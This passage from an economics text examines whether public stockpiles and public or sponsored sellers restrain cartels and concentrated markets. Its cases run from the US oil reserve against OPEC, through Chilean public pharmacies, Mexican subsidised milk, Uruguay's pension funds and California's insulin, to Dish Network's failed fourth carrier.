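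The cartel gains too, with revenue up 6 percent, while the importing country's net benefit rises by 7.7 percent. The cartel could ignore the stockpile and keep charging 50, earning at least as much as before and getting some of the money sooner, so it would choose another price only if it expected to do better still. A government that fills a reserve with oil bought from the cartel is in effect paying it in advance for lower prices later.

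The arrangement may leave the importing country worse off when the resource is limited, as oil is. If there is little left to sell in the second year, no stockpile can push that year's price very low, but the cartel can still charge more in the first year because the government is buying. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, total supply is only slightly more than buyers would take in two years at the ordinary cartel price. The importing country ends up about 7 percent worse off than if it could not stockpile.

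Importers also have a reason to leave stockpiling to one another, since one country's stockpile lowers the price for all of them. Two equal countries acting separately would together store less than 60 percent of what a single country of their combined size would. The IEA's rules about shares and minimum stocks partly solve this problem, although they were designed for disruptions.

### What it costs to drain a reserve

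A reserve can also work without any sales. Take the cartel from the earlier example, which faces demand *P* = 100 − *Q*, has a unit cost of 20, and earns 1,600 a year by selling 40 units at 60. The government holds 100 units and offers to sell them to anyone at 50.

No buyer will now pay the cartel more than 50, so cutting output no longer raises the price. As long as the offer stands, the cartel earns the most by supplying all 50 units that buyers want at that price. It makes 30 on each, or 1,500 in total, and the government sells nothing.

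The cartel's other choice is to drain the reserve by withholding its own output. If it stops selling altogether, buyers take 50 units a year from the government and the reserve is empty after two years. By then the cartel has given up 3,000 in profit to raise its annual profit from 1,500 back to 1,600. At an extra 100 a year, it needs thirty years to recover the loss, even before counting interest.

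Whether the attack pays therefore depends on how patient the cartel is. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the extra profits are worth about 1,900 today but the attack costs about 2,900, so the cartel should leave the reserve alone. At 2 percent, the profits are worth about 4,900 and the attack pays easily. It breaks even at about 3.3 percent.

The government can also defeat the attack by refilling the reserve and renewing its offer, but only if it buys the new stock from sellers outside the cartel. If it buys 100 units from the cartel at 60, the cartel earns 4,000 on the sale. That is more than it gave up to drain the reserve, so it would have good reason to drain it again.

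Speculators can also threaten a reserve, as cartels can. Salant, in *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, points out that speculators attacked earlier government stocks of gold, silver and tin because they expected prices to rise. In the example, a trader who expects the reserve to run out can buy at 50 and hope to sell at 60. But even after the government's stock is gone, the cartel still has to compete with the traders who bought the oil.

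Holding the price lower requires a much larger reserve. If the government offers to sell at 40 instead of 50, the cartel loses 400 a year rather than 100, and withholding a unit costs it only 20 rather than 30. At 5 percent interest, deterring an attack would take about 360 units, or six years of consumption at that price.

Nichols and Zeckhauser reach a similar result in a version of their model with no final year. The government commits to releasing enough stock to wipe out whatever the cartel would gain from a price rise, and the threat alone holds the price down. Using estimates of the demand for OPEC's exports in 1975, they calculate that such a stock would have to contain 98 billion barrels and would cut the price from $7.57 to $3.76 a barrel. The American reserve can currently store about 680 million barrels, according to GAO's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), which is less than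 1 percent of that amount.

A smaller reserve could still support a smaller price cut, as with the offer to sell at 50. But the government has to name a price and convince producers that it will sell at that price for as long as necessary. The American government has never made such an offer.

### The 2022 release

After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden ordered the release of 180 million barrels from the reserve over six months, about a million a day, and other IEA members added 60 million. E&E News' *Biden's use of oil reserves overshadows past presidents* reported that no earlier president had drawn on the reserve repeatedly for months with the open aim of lowering gasoline prices.

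Treasury economists Harris and Wolfram (2022) estimated in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* that the joint release had lowered the price of gasoline by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. They based this on a range for how strongly buyers respond to price. At the low end, a 1 percent fall in price raises oil use by only 0.08 percent, so the price has to fall a long way before buyers will take the extra barrels. At the high end, oil use rises by 0.2 percent.

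Round figures for 2022 give the same answer. The world was using about 100 million barrels a day, so the joint release added 1.33 percent. At the low response, the price must fall by 1.33/0.08, or about 17 percent. At $105 a barrel, that is $17.50, or 42 cents for each of the barrel's 42 gallons. The high response gives a fall of about 7 percent, or 17 cents. A second method, published by Richard Newell and Brian Prest in 2017, uses the change in total stocks rather than the daily flow and puts the effect at 38 cents.

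Other estimates were similar. The research firm ClearView put the effect at about 25 cents between March and December, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *How the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Impacts Oil and Gas Prices*. The economist Lutz Kilian told Mahoning Matters that the reserve's effect on gasoline prices "tends to be modest". Gasoline averaged about $4.49 a gallon that spring, so the Treasury's range is roughly 4 to 9 percent of the price. Prest called finding a reasonable estimate "a really tricky question", as quoted in Planetizen's *Use or Misuse of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2022).

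Harris and Wolfram say they assume that no other producer changes its output in response to the release. This assumption is the weak point for a reader interested in cartels. If producers had offset half of the release, as the cartel in the simple model offsets half of any fixed public supply, the effect would have been only about 8 to 21 cents. Private companies had also added 17 million barrels to their American stocks by mid-July, although the Treasury economists considered this minor.

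On October 5, 2022, OPEC and its partners, including Russia, announced that they would lower their output targets by 2 million barrels a day from November. The actual reduction was smaller because several members were already producing less than their targets. But even a cut of 1 million barrels a day would remove as much oil in six months as the American government had released in the previous six. Two weeks later, Biden announced a sale of 15 million barrels for December delivery, equal to about one week of the announced cut.

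The release of oil from the reserve did not prevent OPEC and its partners from cutting output, though the episode does not show that it provoked the cut. They attributed the cut to the weakening world economy, and falling demand would lead a cartel to cut output whether or not anyone had been selling from a stockpile. They may instead have been waiting for the release to run down, and Saudi Arabia did criticise the use of emergency stocks to influence prices. The timing fits either explanation.

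The government also said it would refill the reserve once oil fell to about $70 a barrel. Lauerman (2024), in *US SPR takes on new role*, describes this as an at least implicit price band, with sales when oil is expensive and purchases when it is cheap. The stock rose slowly, from 359.5 million barrels in February 2024 to 415.4 million two years later, according to Rigzone's *How Full Is the USA Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). The increase of 56 million barrels was less than a third of what the government had sold in 2022. Congress helped by cancelling sales it had ordered for 2024 to 2027, which would have cut the reserve to about 200 million barrels.

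### The war on Iran

The next emergency therefore began with the reserve well below its old level. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf. On March 11 the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest joint release in the agency's history. The American share was 172 million barrels. The government would lend this oil to companies rather than sell it, and they would have to return it plus a premium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) said that delivery would take about 120 days and that the government had arranged to get back about 200 million barrels within a year.

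By mid-October IEA members had released about 330 million barrels and had about 100 million left to release, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Some had released more than they first promised. By then the most serious shortage was diesel, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. The American reserve holds only crude oil, which helps only to a limited extent when refineries are the bottleneck. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the leaders of seven large economies backed a release of 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel in the first 20 days. Analysts at JPMorgan saw this as faster delivery of oil already promised.

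This tells us little about restraining a cartel, because many exporters in the Gulf could not get their oil out, and they had not agreed to withhold it to raise its price. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that when the release began, IEA head Fatih Birol said reopening the strait mattered most. Even if no cartel changes its policy, stocks can replace missing barrels until ships sail again. Comparing prices before and after the release would mostly measure the effect of the war.

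The war does matter for any later contest with OPEC, because it drew down the stock. The American reserve held 270.5 million barrels on November 27, just above its lowest level since records began in 1982, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). It was on course to fall to about 243 million. Some of the remaining oil may be hard to use, because emptying the caverns too far could damage them, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright has warned.

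### Too small, or too political?

The U.S. strategic reserve is too small to offset a long OPEC cut. If OPEC and its partners actually cut 2 million barrels a day, the 415 million barrels that the United States held in February 2026 would have replaced the missing oil for about seven months, but producers can keep a cut going for years. A cartel's cuts are persistent almost by definition. *A Ban on U.S. Crude Oil Exports Would Not Lower Gasoline Prices*, a Dallas Fed article from January 2022, warned that the success of past releases in covering temporary shortfalls is little evidence of how well releases would cover persistent ones.

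The political objection is that producers might not believe a threat to sell. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *A Legislative ATM*, Congress has sold about 170 million barrels just to raise revenue, and witnesses at hearings complained that it was treating the reserve as a "legislative ATM". Republicans accused Biden of selling oil to lower fuel prices before the 2022 elections. GAO found that Congress had set no target for the reserve's size. Producers can reasonably expect such a government's sales to depend on how angry voters are, whatever the producers do. For a similar reason, fixed sales made the aluminium stockpile a weaker threat after 1965.

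Supporters of a more active reserve reply that it only has to help other producers expand, not outlast OPEC. Employ America's *Contingent Supply* (2022) argued that the US government was better equipped to steady oil prices than at any time since OPEC's creation. Shale had made the country the world's largest oil producer, the reserve had room for more oil, and the Energy Department was proposing more flexible ways to buy it.

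In 2022 oil for immediate delivery cost much more than oil for delivery a year or two later, and a company planning a new well cares mainly about the later price. If the government sells now and commits to buying later, it lowers today's price and raises the later one, which encourages drilling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oil Patch Reaction to Biden's Latest Move to Lower Pump Prices* (2022) quotes the analyst Rory Johnston making this case in April 2022, though he doubted whether the administration could do it.

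A guaranteed purchase price is a good answer to the objection about the reserve's size, since new wells can keep producing after the reserve is empty. It is a weaker answer to the political objection, because drillers have to trust a promise that a later president or Congress may not keep, and the slow refill after 2022 gave them little reason to trust it. The guarantee also supports the world price of oil, which helps OPEC's members as well as its rivals, as a similar promise helped the aluminium producers.

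By December 2026 the government had plenty of empty storage and little oil to sell. It could still encourage drilling by promising to buy oil, but companies already owe it roughly 200 million barrels, and returning them will add to demand. Some of the profit from that demand will go to OPEC.

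## Public sellers of medicines in Chile and California

A public pharmacy can sell the same pills as a private chain for a third of the price and still attract few of the chain's customers, because they would have to travel further and wait longer. Local governments in Chile had this problem when they began opening pharmacies after 2015, in a market where the big chains had fixed prices. The problem doesn't arise with government oil reserves, because reserve oil is interchangeable with OPEC oil and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

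### From a cartel to 146 public pharmacies

In 2008 Chileans learned that the country's three largest pharmacy chains had been colluding to keep drug prices high. The chains lost an antitrust case but continued to dominate the market. Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, put their combined market share at about 80 percent and the average retail margin at 40 percent. The government did not control drug prices, and insurance covered little of what patients bought in private pharmacies.

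Chile's first public pharmacy opened in October 2015, in a large county with a left-wing mayor. The mayor's popularity rose sharply, and dozens of mayors from every party followed with public pharmacies of their own, many of them in the months before the local elections of October 2016. By the end of 2018, 146 of the country's 344 counties had one.

These pharmacies could not by law seek a profit, and they added little or nothing to what they paid for drugs. Most also bought cheaply through a public agency that negotiates with manufacturers on behalf of hospitals and clinics. On average they charged 34 percent of what private pharmacies charged for the same drug.

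However, the public pharmacies were much less convenient. Each county had only one, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. Public pharmacies typically stocked about two versions of a medicine, compared with about fifteen in private ones. They also had shorter opening hours and longer queues, and most required customers to enrol with proof of address.

The first public pharmacy opened seven years after the scandal, and Atal and colleagues did not test whether the chains were still colluding. Their study shows how a concentrated market with a record of collusion reacted to a public rival, but not whether the rival could break up a cartel. Some of the private pharmacies had never belonged to the earlier cartel. Independent shops had about a fifth of the market and little buying power, and critics called the new competition unfair to them.

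### Why private prices went up

Atal and colleagues relied on differences in when counties opened public pharmacies. They did not simply compare counties with and without one, because the counties that opened them were larger and richer and already had higher drug prices. Among counties that opened a pharmacy, the date had little to do with the local drug market and depended partly on unexpected delays in getting health permits. The researchers tracked monthly prices and sales in 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018, and checked that these had not already been diverging before the pharmacies opened.

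Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the area were selling about 4 percent less and charging about 1 percent more than they otherwise would have, and both effects were still growing.

An example shows why a seller might raise its price after a cheaper rival arrives. Suppose a chain pays 10 for a drug and has 100 customers. Sixty of them value convenience and will pay up to 30, while the other forty will pay no more than 24. The chain does best by charging 24, which earns it 14 on each of 100 sales, or 1,400. At 30 it would keep only sixty customers and earn 1,200.

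A public pharmacy now opens across town and sells the drug for 8. The forty thriftier customers leave, and the chain could win them back only by cutting its price almost to cost. It earns 840 from the remaining sixty if it keeps charging 24, and 1,200 if it raises the price to 30. The chain earns less than before, but with the thriftier customers gone, it no longer has a reason to hold its price down.

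This works only if the other sixty find the public pharmacy too much trouble. If it had long opening hours and a branch nearby, they too would switch when the chain charged more than 18, so the chain would charge 18 and earn 480. The private price would then fall by a quarter instead of rising by a quarter, with the same public price of 8.

Some of the detailed results fit this account. Private pharmacies close to the public one lost more sales (4.4 percent, against 3.2 percent elsewhere) and raised their prices less (0.7 percent, against 1.3 percent). The results on product range are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, private prices rose more where the public pharmacy had a relatively poor selection, but the table of estimates shows the reverse, with a rise of 1.3 percent where the selection was relatively good and 0.7 percent where it was poor. If the table is right, a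 better-stocked public pharmacy may have drawn away more of the thrifty customers without attracting the rest.

Researchers have seen the same thing with American brand-name drugs, whose prices sometimes rise when cheap generic copies arrive. The American Economic Association's *Expanding public options* (2024) notes that economists call this the "generic paradox".

### Who gained, and at what cost

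Of every $100 that Chileans had been spending in private pharmacies, about $3.90 of purchases moved to public ones, where they cost $1.34. The other $96.10 of purchases cost $97.06 after private pharmacies raised their prices. The total bill was $98.40, a saving of 1.6 percent. Without the price rise, the saving would have been about 2.6 percent.

People who switched to public pharmacies saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed with private pharmacies paid $2.20 more. Patients with chronic illnesses who switched saved about $551 a year, when the median monthly wage was around $670.

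Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would save consumers $61.5 million a year. In the average county, consumers would save $178,636 and the pharmacy would lose $164,442, so the benefit exceeds the cost by 8.6 percent. This margin is uncertain because the estimated loss comes from small changes in local spending and revenue that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier version, Atal and colleagues (2021) found a margin of 52 percent. The estimated saving hardly changed between versions and was 1.5 percent at its lowest, in the December 2022 version. The pharmacies probably came close to paying for themselves, not counting the time their customers spent travelling and queuing. The researchers found no sign that the pharmacies improved people's health.

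Although most customers paid slightly more, the mayors may still have gained votes. Shortly before the 2016 elections, the research team enrolled 826 people leaving private pharmacies in Santiago and gave a randomly chosen group a flyer about the local public pharmacy's location, low prices and long waits. Two months later, the team reached 514 of the 826 by telephone. About 25 percent of those who had not received the flyer reported voting for the sitting mayor. The share was about 6 percentage points higher among those who had received it, though in a sample this small the difference could be chance. If the effect is real, mayors can benefit from opening public pharmacies even if the pharmacies don't restrain private prices, so their popularity is poor evidence that they do.

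### Milk in Mexico

In Mexico, by contrast, public entry lowered private milk prices. A government company called Liconsa sells subsidised milk there through its own shops. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, used household purchase records to study more than 1,500 shop openings. A year after a shop opened nearby, the price of private milk had fallen by 2.3 percent. No private suppliers seem to have left the market. Prices of other goods, such as soft drinks, did not show the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the shops caused the fall.

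The Mexican government's offer was no better than the one in Chile, so it doesn't explain the difference. Liconsa's milk cost about a third as much as private brands, almost the same discount as in Chile, and did worse than those brands in a blind tasting. Customers also needed a ration card and had to buy at set times, sometimes as early as 6:30 in the morning.

The range of households willing to put up with all this seems to matter more. In January 2010, 18 percent of households in the study bought some government milk, as did 15 percent of those with high social status. More than 90 percent of Mexican households had at least one member who qualified for it. A private dairy that raised its price could therefore lose customers of almost every kind. Government milk also made up 13 percent of the value of urban milk sales, while Chile's public pharmacies had only about 4 percent of their market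 by the end of 2018.

Jiménez-Hernández and Seira also modelled what would have happened if the government had closed the shops and spent the same money on milk vouchers. Private sellers would have raised their prices and captured about 26 percent of the subsidy, much as American colleges did when students received public aid.

Two experiments had results similar to the milk study's. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2017) examined a programme that trucked boxes of food to randomly chosen Mexican villages. Local food prices fell by 4 percent compared with villages that received nothing. Inconvenience was hardly an issue, since the food came to the village. In the Dominican Republic, Busso and Galiani ran a field experiment in which the new sellers were small private shops rather than government ones. Atal and colleagues cite it as another case in which existing shops lost customers and lowered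 their prices. The new shops were ordinary ones, so a typical customer had little reason to avoid them.

### A pension fund with 40 percent of the market

Workers in Uruguay save for retirement through one of four funds. Three are private, but the public fund is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of members. It began cutting its fee in 2006 and had halved it by 2014, according to *Regulation by Public Options* (Blanchard, Fleitas and González Valdenegro, 2026). The private funds reduced their fees only slightly, and their profits rose.

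They could do this because only 0.3 percent of members switched funds in an average year, nearly all of them to the public one. A private fund that matched the lower fee would have given up income from all its existing members to keep the few who might leave.

The public fund still seems to have some effect on its rivals. In the paper's model, replacing it with a fourth private fund would raise the other three funds' fees by 8 percent. The average fee would rise by 44 percent, mainly because the public fund's own members would pay two and a half times as much. But if the public fund put even less weight on profit, private funds would charge more to the members least likely to leave, and low-paid workers in those funds would be worse off. Customers divide much as they do in Chile, except that here habit rather than inconvenience keeps people with the private sellers.

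| | Public seller's share of the market | Effect on private prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies in Chile | About 4% | Up 1% | Prices before and after openings |
| Milk in Mexico | 13% | Down 2.3% | Prices before and after openings |
| Pension fund in Uruguay | Nearly 40% | Down about 7% | Model comparing it with a private fund |

Market share alone can't explain these differences, and three cases are too few to establish what does. But the cases suggest that a public rival lowers private prices only if the private sellers' remaining customers might leave too. Power companies near the Tennessee Valley Authority cut their rates by 30 percent. They risked losing whole towns at once, including customers who would never have switched on their own.

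Uruguay eventually lowered fees without relying on members to switch funds. In 2018 its parliament capped every fund's fee at one and a half times the lowest in the market, and by the time the cap was fully in force in 2020, private fees had fallen by half. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the cap did more for workers than a more generous public fund would have.

The cap, however, depended on the public fund, which charged the lowest fee in the market. With only private funds, all charging about the same, a limit of one and a half times the lowest fee would have changed nothing. The law in effect made the public fund's fee the benchmark for private fees, and it applied the resulting cap to workers who would never have compared fees themselves.

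### California puts its name on insulin

Chile's public pharmacies competed with shops but bought from the usual manufacturers, while California has tried to compete with the manufacturers' own brands. Governor Gavin Newsom announced in 2019 that the state would develop, produce and distribute generic drugs, and a 2020 law allowed it to do so, according to *Making prescription drugs more affordable for Californians*, published by CalRx, the state's drug label. Three companies, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, control more than 90 percent of the world's insulin market.

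California does not own a factory. KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* reports that the state signed a $50 million contract with Civica, a non-profit drug maker, to develop an insulin for it. HealthDay (2025) puts the state's total investment at $100 million. Civica is therefore a sponsored entrant rather than a public firm. Its insulin for California is not ready yet. CalRx's *Low-cost, biosimilar insulin for all Californians who need it* describes the current product as a "white label" launch with Civica and Biocon Biologics, meaning that the state puts its own label on an existing insulin.

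Sales began on January 1, 2026, at a suggested price of no more than $55 for a pack of five pens, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces affordable CalRx® insulin, $11 a pen* (2025). Pharmacies pay $45 per pack, which is meant to cover production and distribution without profit, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *California Becomes First U.S. State to Market and Sell Its Own Insulin*. The state says that popular brands cost between $89 and $411 before discounts and pharmacy markups.

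In the first seven months, California distributed more than 120,000 packs of insulin. If a typical user needs one pack a month, that is enough for about 17,000 people. Nearly 3.7 million adults in the state have a diabetes diagnosis, though many of them don't take insulin. Use may be lower still, because the state does not know how many packs pharmacies have dispensed. KFF Health News found one pharmacist in San Francisco who had stocked two boxes and sold neither, and another in Sacramento who had never heard of the product. Geoffrey Joyce, a health economist at the University of Southern California, called the effort "largely symbolic" at this stage.

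Ignorance is only part of the problem, because many insured patients already pay much less than the list price. KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026) reports that 29 states and the District of Columbia limit what privately insured patients pay for insulin, and drug makers advertise caps of $35 a month. A patient who pays $35 for a familiar brand has no reason to pay $55 for the state's insulin.

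The insurer, which pays the rest of the bill, may also have little reason to switch, because makers often refund part of the list price to insurers or to the middlemen who manage their drug benefits. If a brand lists at $300 and its maker refunds $250, it costs the insurer $50, which is less than a $55 product. Only four insurers had agreed to cover CalRx insulin by August 2026.

The state's insulin may therefore attract mainly people without insurance, who were paying close to the list price. That would help them a great deal. But if the Chilean results are any guide, a maker that loses only these customers has little reason to charge its other customers less.

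### Did California bring down list prices?

In March 2023, almost three years before California's insulin went on sale, all three big makers announced cuts of 70 percent or more in the list prices of some of their best-known insulins. The last of these cuts took effect in January 2024. The makers could have been responding to the threat of competition from California, which had been planning to enter the market since 2019, but they cannot have been responding to sales lost to the state.

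A change in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, explains the timing better. Drug makers must pay Medicaid a rebate on every sale, made up of a basic share of the price, usually 23.1 percent, and a penalty equal to any price increase above inflation. The total rebate could not exceed the price itself until January 2024, when a law passed in 2021 removed that limit.

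Suppose a pack of insulin sells for $300 but would cost $60 if its price had kept pace with inflation. The basic rebate is $69 and the penalty is $240, for a total of $309. Under the old rule, the maker paid $300 and in effect gave the drug away. Under the new rule, it would lose $9 on every pack sold to a Medicaid patient. If the maker cut the price to $75, the rebate would drop to about $32 and the maker would keep $43.

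For an insulin whose price had risen sharply, a large cut could therefore raise the maker's income from Medicaid. The maker would earn less from customers who had been paying the full price, but it was already giving much of that income back to private insurers as refunds. Both the rule and the price cuts covered the whole country and all three makers at once.

California may still have had some influence, since its threat to sell its own insulin added to the political pressure on the makers over prices. But they had good reason to cut their prices by January 2024 even if California had done nothing, so the cuts are weak evidence that the threat lowered prices.

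California's influence may grow if Civica finishes developing the state's own long-acting insulin and adds a planned rapid-acting one, which would compete with a different set of brands. For now, the state can offer a low price, but it relies on another company's product to meet any rise in demand.

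## A sponsored entrant that withdrew and a state bank that joined its rivals

Dish Network, a satellite television company, entered the American mobile phone market in 2020 by reselling a rival's service, much as California now puts its label on another company's insulin. The government expected Dish to build its own network within a few years and become the country's fourth national carrier. Dish built much of that network, but in 2025 its parent company agreed to accept about $40 billion for airwaves that the network used.

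Portugal's state-owned bank, Caixa Geral de Depósitos, stayed in its market, but according to the country's competition authority, it exchanged commercial data with competing private banks for more than ten years.

### Why three carriers worried officials

In April 2018 T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint for about $26 billion. They were the two smallest of the four national carriers, behind Verizon and AT&T, and appealed mainly to customers who wanted a low price. The complaint in *United States et al. v. Deutsche Telekom AG et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) describes a price war between their prepaid brands in 2017. Sprint's Boost offered four lines for $100, T-Mobile's Metro replied with three for $90, and Boost then offered five for $100. Verizon and AT&T felt the pressure too, and introduced unlimited data plans only after Sprint and T-Mobile had.

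The merger would leave three carriers, each with about a third of the market. Officials feared that the merged company would compete less hard, and that all three would find it easier to coordinate their prices and promotions. The carriers could do this without a secret agreement. Among identical firms that compete on price, the critical discount factor is 3/4 for four firms and 2/3 for three, so tacit collusion becomes easier when one firm disappears. The merger would also remove Sprint, described in the complaint as the industry's low-price leader. A private newcomer was unlikely to replace it soon, because a national carrier needs airwaves, towers and shops across the country.

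The Justice Department settled instead of going to trial to stop the merger. Fourteen states and the District of Columbia sued separately and lost. The department later pointed out that the judge in their case had relied partly on the settlement's ability to protect competition. The merger therefore went ahead partly because of a planned fourth network that had not yet been built.

### What Dish received and what it promised

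Dish paid $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including Boost, which had about 9 million customers, according to East Idaho News' *T-Mobile’s mega-merger with Sprint can move forward, Justice Department says*. It could also buy Sprint's licences in the 800 MHz band for $3.6 billion. (A licence gives a company the right to use a particular slice of the airwaves, or spectrum.)

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2019), T-Mobile also had to carry Dish's customers on its network for at least seven years, on commercially reasonable terms, and offer Dish the cell sites and shops that T-Mobile was closing. Both companies had to support phones that can change carrier without a new SIM card, which would make it easier for customers to switch to Dish.

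In return, Dish had to offer ordinary monthly contracts within a year and keep its earlier promise to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, to meet a series of network deadlines in June 2023. The settlement provided for a trustee to monitor its progress. Because Dish would be both T-Mobile's customer and its competitor, the two had to keep each other's confidential information away from staff who could use it to coordinate.

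Dish already owned a large amount of spectrum that it had never used. The department thought this made Dish the only suitable buyer, since it could use that spectrum and would not have to start from nothing. But Dish could also sell this valuable spectrum if its mobile business disappointed. The settlement prohibited Dish from selling the assets it got from T-Mobile to any national carrier, but did not cover the spectrum it already had. Dish's promises to the FCC did include limits on spectrum sales, according to the National Law Review, so the remaining protection depended on the FCC's willingness to enforce them.

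The replacement was also much smaller than the original. Sprint had more than 54 million customers at the end of 2018, six times as many as Dish acquired.

### How far the network got

Dish announced in June 2023 that its network reached 70 percent of the American population, the level it had promised the FCC. Charlie Ergen, Dish's co-founder, said in 2025 that the company had met all of the FCC's construction milestones, as TheWrap reported.

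Coverage did not bring in many customers, however. Boost had 7.38 million wireless subscribers in the middle of 2026 (Advanced Television, *EchoStar Q2 revenue falls*, 2026). It lost another 182,000 in the next three months, more than twice as many as Wall Street had expected, leaving nearly 7.2 million (Neenan, *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected*, 2026). That is a fifth fewer than Dish started with. The decline was not steady, since the business gained 212,000 subscribers in the second quarter of 2025, just before Dish's parent company, EchoStar, gave up on the network.

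On August 26, 2025, EchoStar (2025) announced that it would sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion. Boost would keep its own core network, the central computers that route calls and data, but would rely on AT&T's cell sites. Less than two weeks later, EchoStar agreed to sell more spectrum to SpaceX for about $17 billion, according to Telecompetitor (2025). Brome (2025), in *Boost Mobile Gives up on Building Its Own Network*, reported that EchoStar would gradually shut down parts of the radio network it had spent several years building.

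IEEE ComSoc's *Huge significance of EchoStar’s AWS-4 spectrum sale to SpaceX* (2025) described the result as a return to a three-carrier market. AT&T, one of the carriers Dish was meant to discipline, had bought part of the spectrum and become Boost's main supplier.

Dish's effect on prices is hard to establish. *T-Mobile, Sprint Merger Raised Prices for Wireless Services Nationwide, Antitrust Lawsuit Alleges* reports that customers who sued over the merger allege that it raised prices and that T-Mobile and Sprint never expected Dish to become a viable fourth competitor. Researchers compared regions when they studied Chile's public pharmacies, but they can't do that here because the merger affected the whole country at once. Higher prices after a merger also don't prove that the remaining companies are coordinating, since each may simply face less competition.

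### Five reasons to give up

Dish's television business was supposed to help it through the expensive early years, but its television subscribers fell from more than 12 million at the end of 2018 to 6.39 million by mid-2026. That summer its television companies filed for bankruptcy protection with $14 billion of debt, which they proposed to reduce with money from the AT&T sale, according to Law360's *DISH Hits Ch. 11 With $14B In Debt*.

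Debt had already limited what Dish could build, and in 2024 it let its right to buy Sprint's 800 MHz spectrum lapse rather than pay the $3.6 billion. *SpaceX eyes US carrier acquisition for its growing cellular ambitions* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in October 2026 to pay $8 billion for spectrum in the same band. The two packages may have differed, but the price suggests that a richer company would have found the original offer attractive.

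Until its own network was ready, Dish also had to buy most of its service from a competitor. Suppose an extra customer costs T-Mobile $5 a month to serve, and T-Mobile charges Dish $20 for the same service. Dish can't profitably charge less than $20, even though T-Mobile could. T-Mobile also makes $15 a month on each customer Dish wins, which is added profit if the customer came from AT&T and offsets lost profit if the customer came from T-Mobile. Such a reseller may put some pressure on retail prices, but its supplier largely determines how low it can set its own.

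In this example, Dish would save $15 a month, or $180 a year, for each customer it moved onto its own network. With 9 million customers, it would save about $1.6 billion a year. If it instead sold the spectrum for $40 billion and invested the money at 5 percent, it would earn $2 billion a year before tax and would no longer have to pay for towers. Dish would need at least 11 million customers for the network to be the better choice, and more once the cost of running the network is included.

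Weak demand therefore did Dish more damage than the lost subscriptions alone. The Justice Department had given Dish a customer base because a network is more worthwhile when more people use it. With 7.2 million customers, the annual saving in the example falls to about $1.3 billion, but the spectrum is still worth as much to a buyer.

The last cause was the government itself. In May 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, began reviewing whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations, after SpaceX complained that EchoStar's spectrum was "chronically underused". Carr also objected to the extra time the FCC had given Dish under the previous administration to finish its network. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) reported that Carr had threatened to revoke the licences and "essentially forced" the company to sell spectrum. The buyers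 included AT&T and SpaceX.

This pressure made waiting far riskier. Even a one-in-five chance of losing licences worth $40 billion is an expected loss of $8 billion. EchoStar presented the AT&T deal as a step towards resolving the FCC's inquiries, which supports the view that the agency determined the timing.

It is harder to say whether Dish would have stayed without the FCC's threat. It had just gained subscribers and obtained more time, so it might well have continued for a few years. But its debts were large, and buyers were willing to pay more for the spectrum than Dish was likely to earn by using it. The price of spectrum made a sale likely eventually, and the FCC's threat probably determined when it happened.

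Regulators had a reasonable argument for the sales. Within weeks of announcing its purchase, AT&T was using some of the spectrum at 23,000 sites, and the FCC (2026) said this had raised download speeds by up to 80 percent. In approving both deals, the agency predicted that phone service from SpaceX's satellites would bring new competition and lower prices. Better use of the airwaves is a benefit, but the spectrum sold to AT&T strengthened an existing carrier, so any new competition would have to come from SpaceX.

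SpaceX may also take over Dish's customers, as it has held talks about buying Boost. In *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*, de Looper (2026) reported that analysts doubted SpaceX would inherit Boost's contracts with those two carriers. If they are right, SpaceX could buy the customers without getting access to the cell sites that serve them, and dependence on other carriers' networks could limit it as it limited Dish.

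Suppliers are still trying to get paid for the old network. Dish's wireless subsidiary is in bankruptcy too, and was in mediation with the large tower companies until November 18, 2026, according to *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for valid claims. Suppliers will remember what happened when this company left, so the next one a government sponsors may have to offer them better terms.

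Reynolds and Kaiser, which lasted as aluminium producers, received working factories at well below cost. Dish received customers and temporary access to a rival's network, but had to build its own network, which was the expensive part. A stronger settlement could have required T-Mobile to hand over a working regional network, or barred Dish from selling any spectrum to the three large carriers. The first would have cost T-Mobile more, and the second might have left a failing company holding spectrum that others needed. Either would have made it harder for Dish to end up as a customer of the large carriers.

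### Portugal's largest bank and its rivals

Caixa Geral de Depósitos, unlike Dish, had both size and money. It was the largest of the 14 banks in a case that Portugal's Competition Authority decided in September 2019. The authority imposed fines totalling €225 million for exchanges of commercial data between 2002 and 2013. Caixa received the highest fine, €82 million. Barclays, which had reported the exchange, paid nothing.

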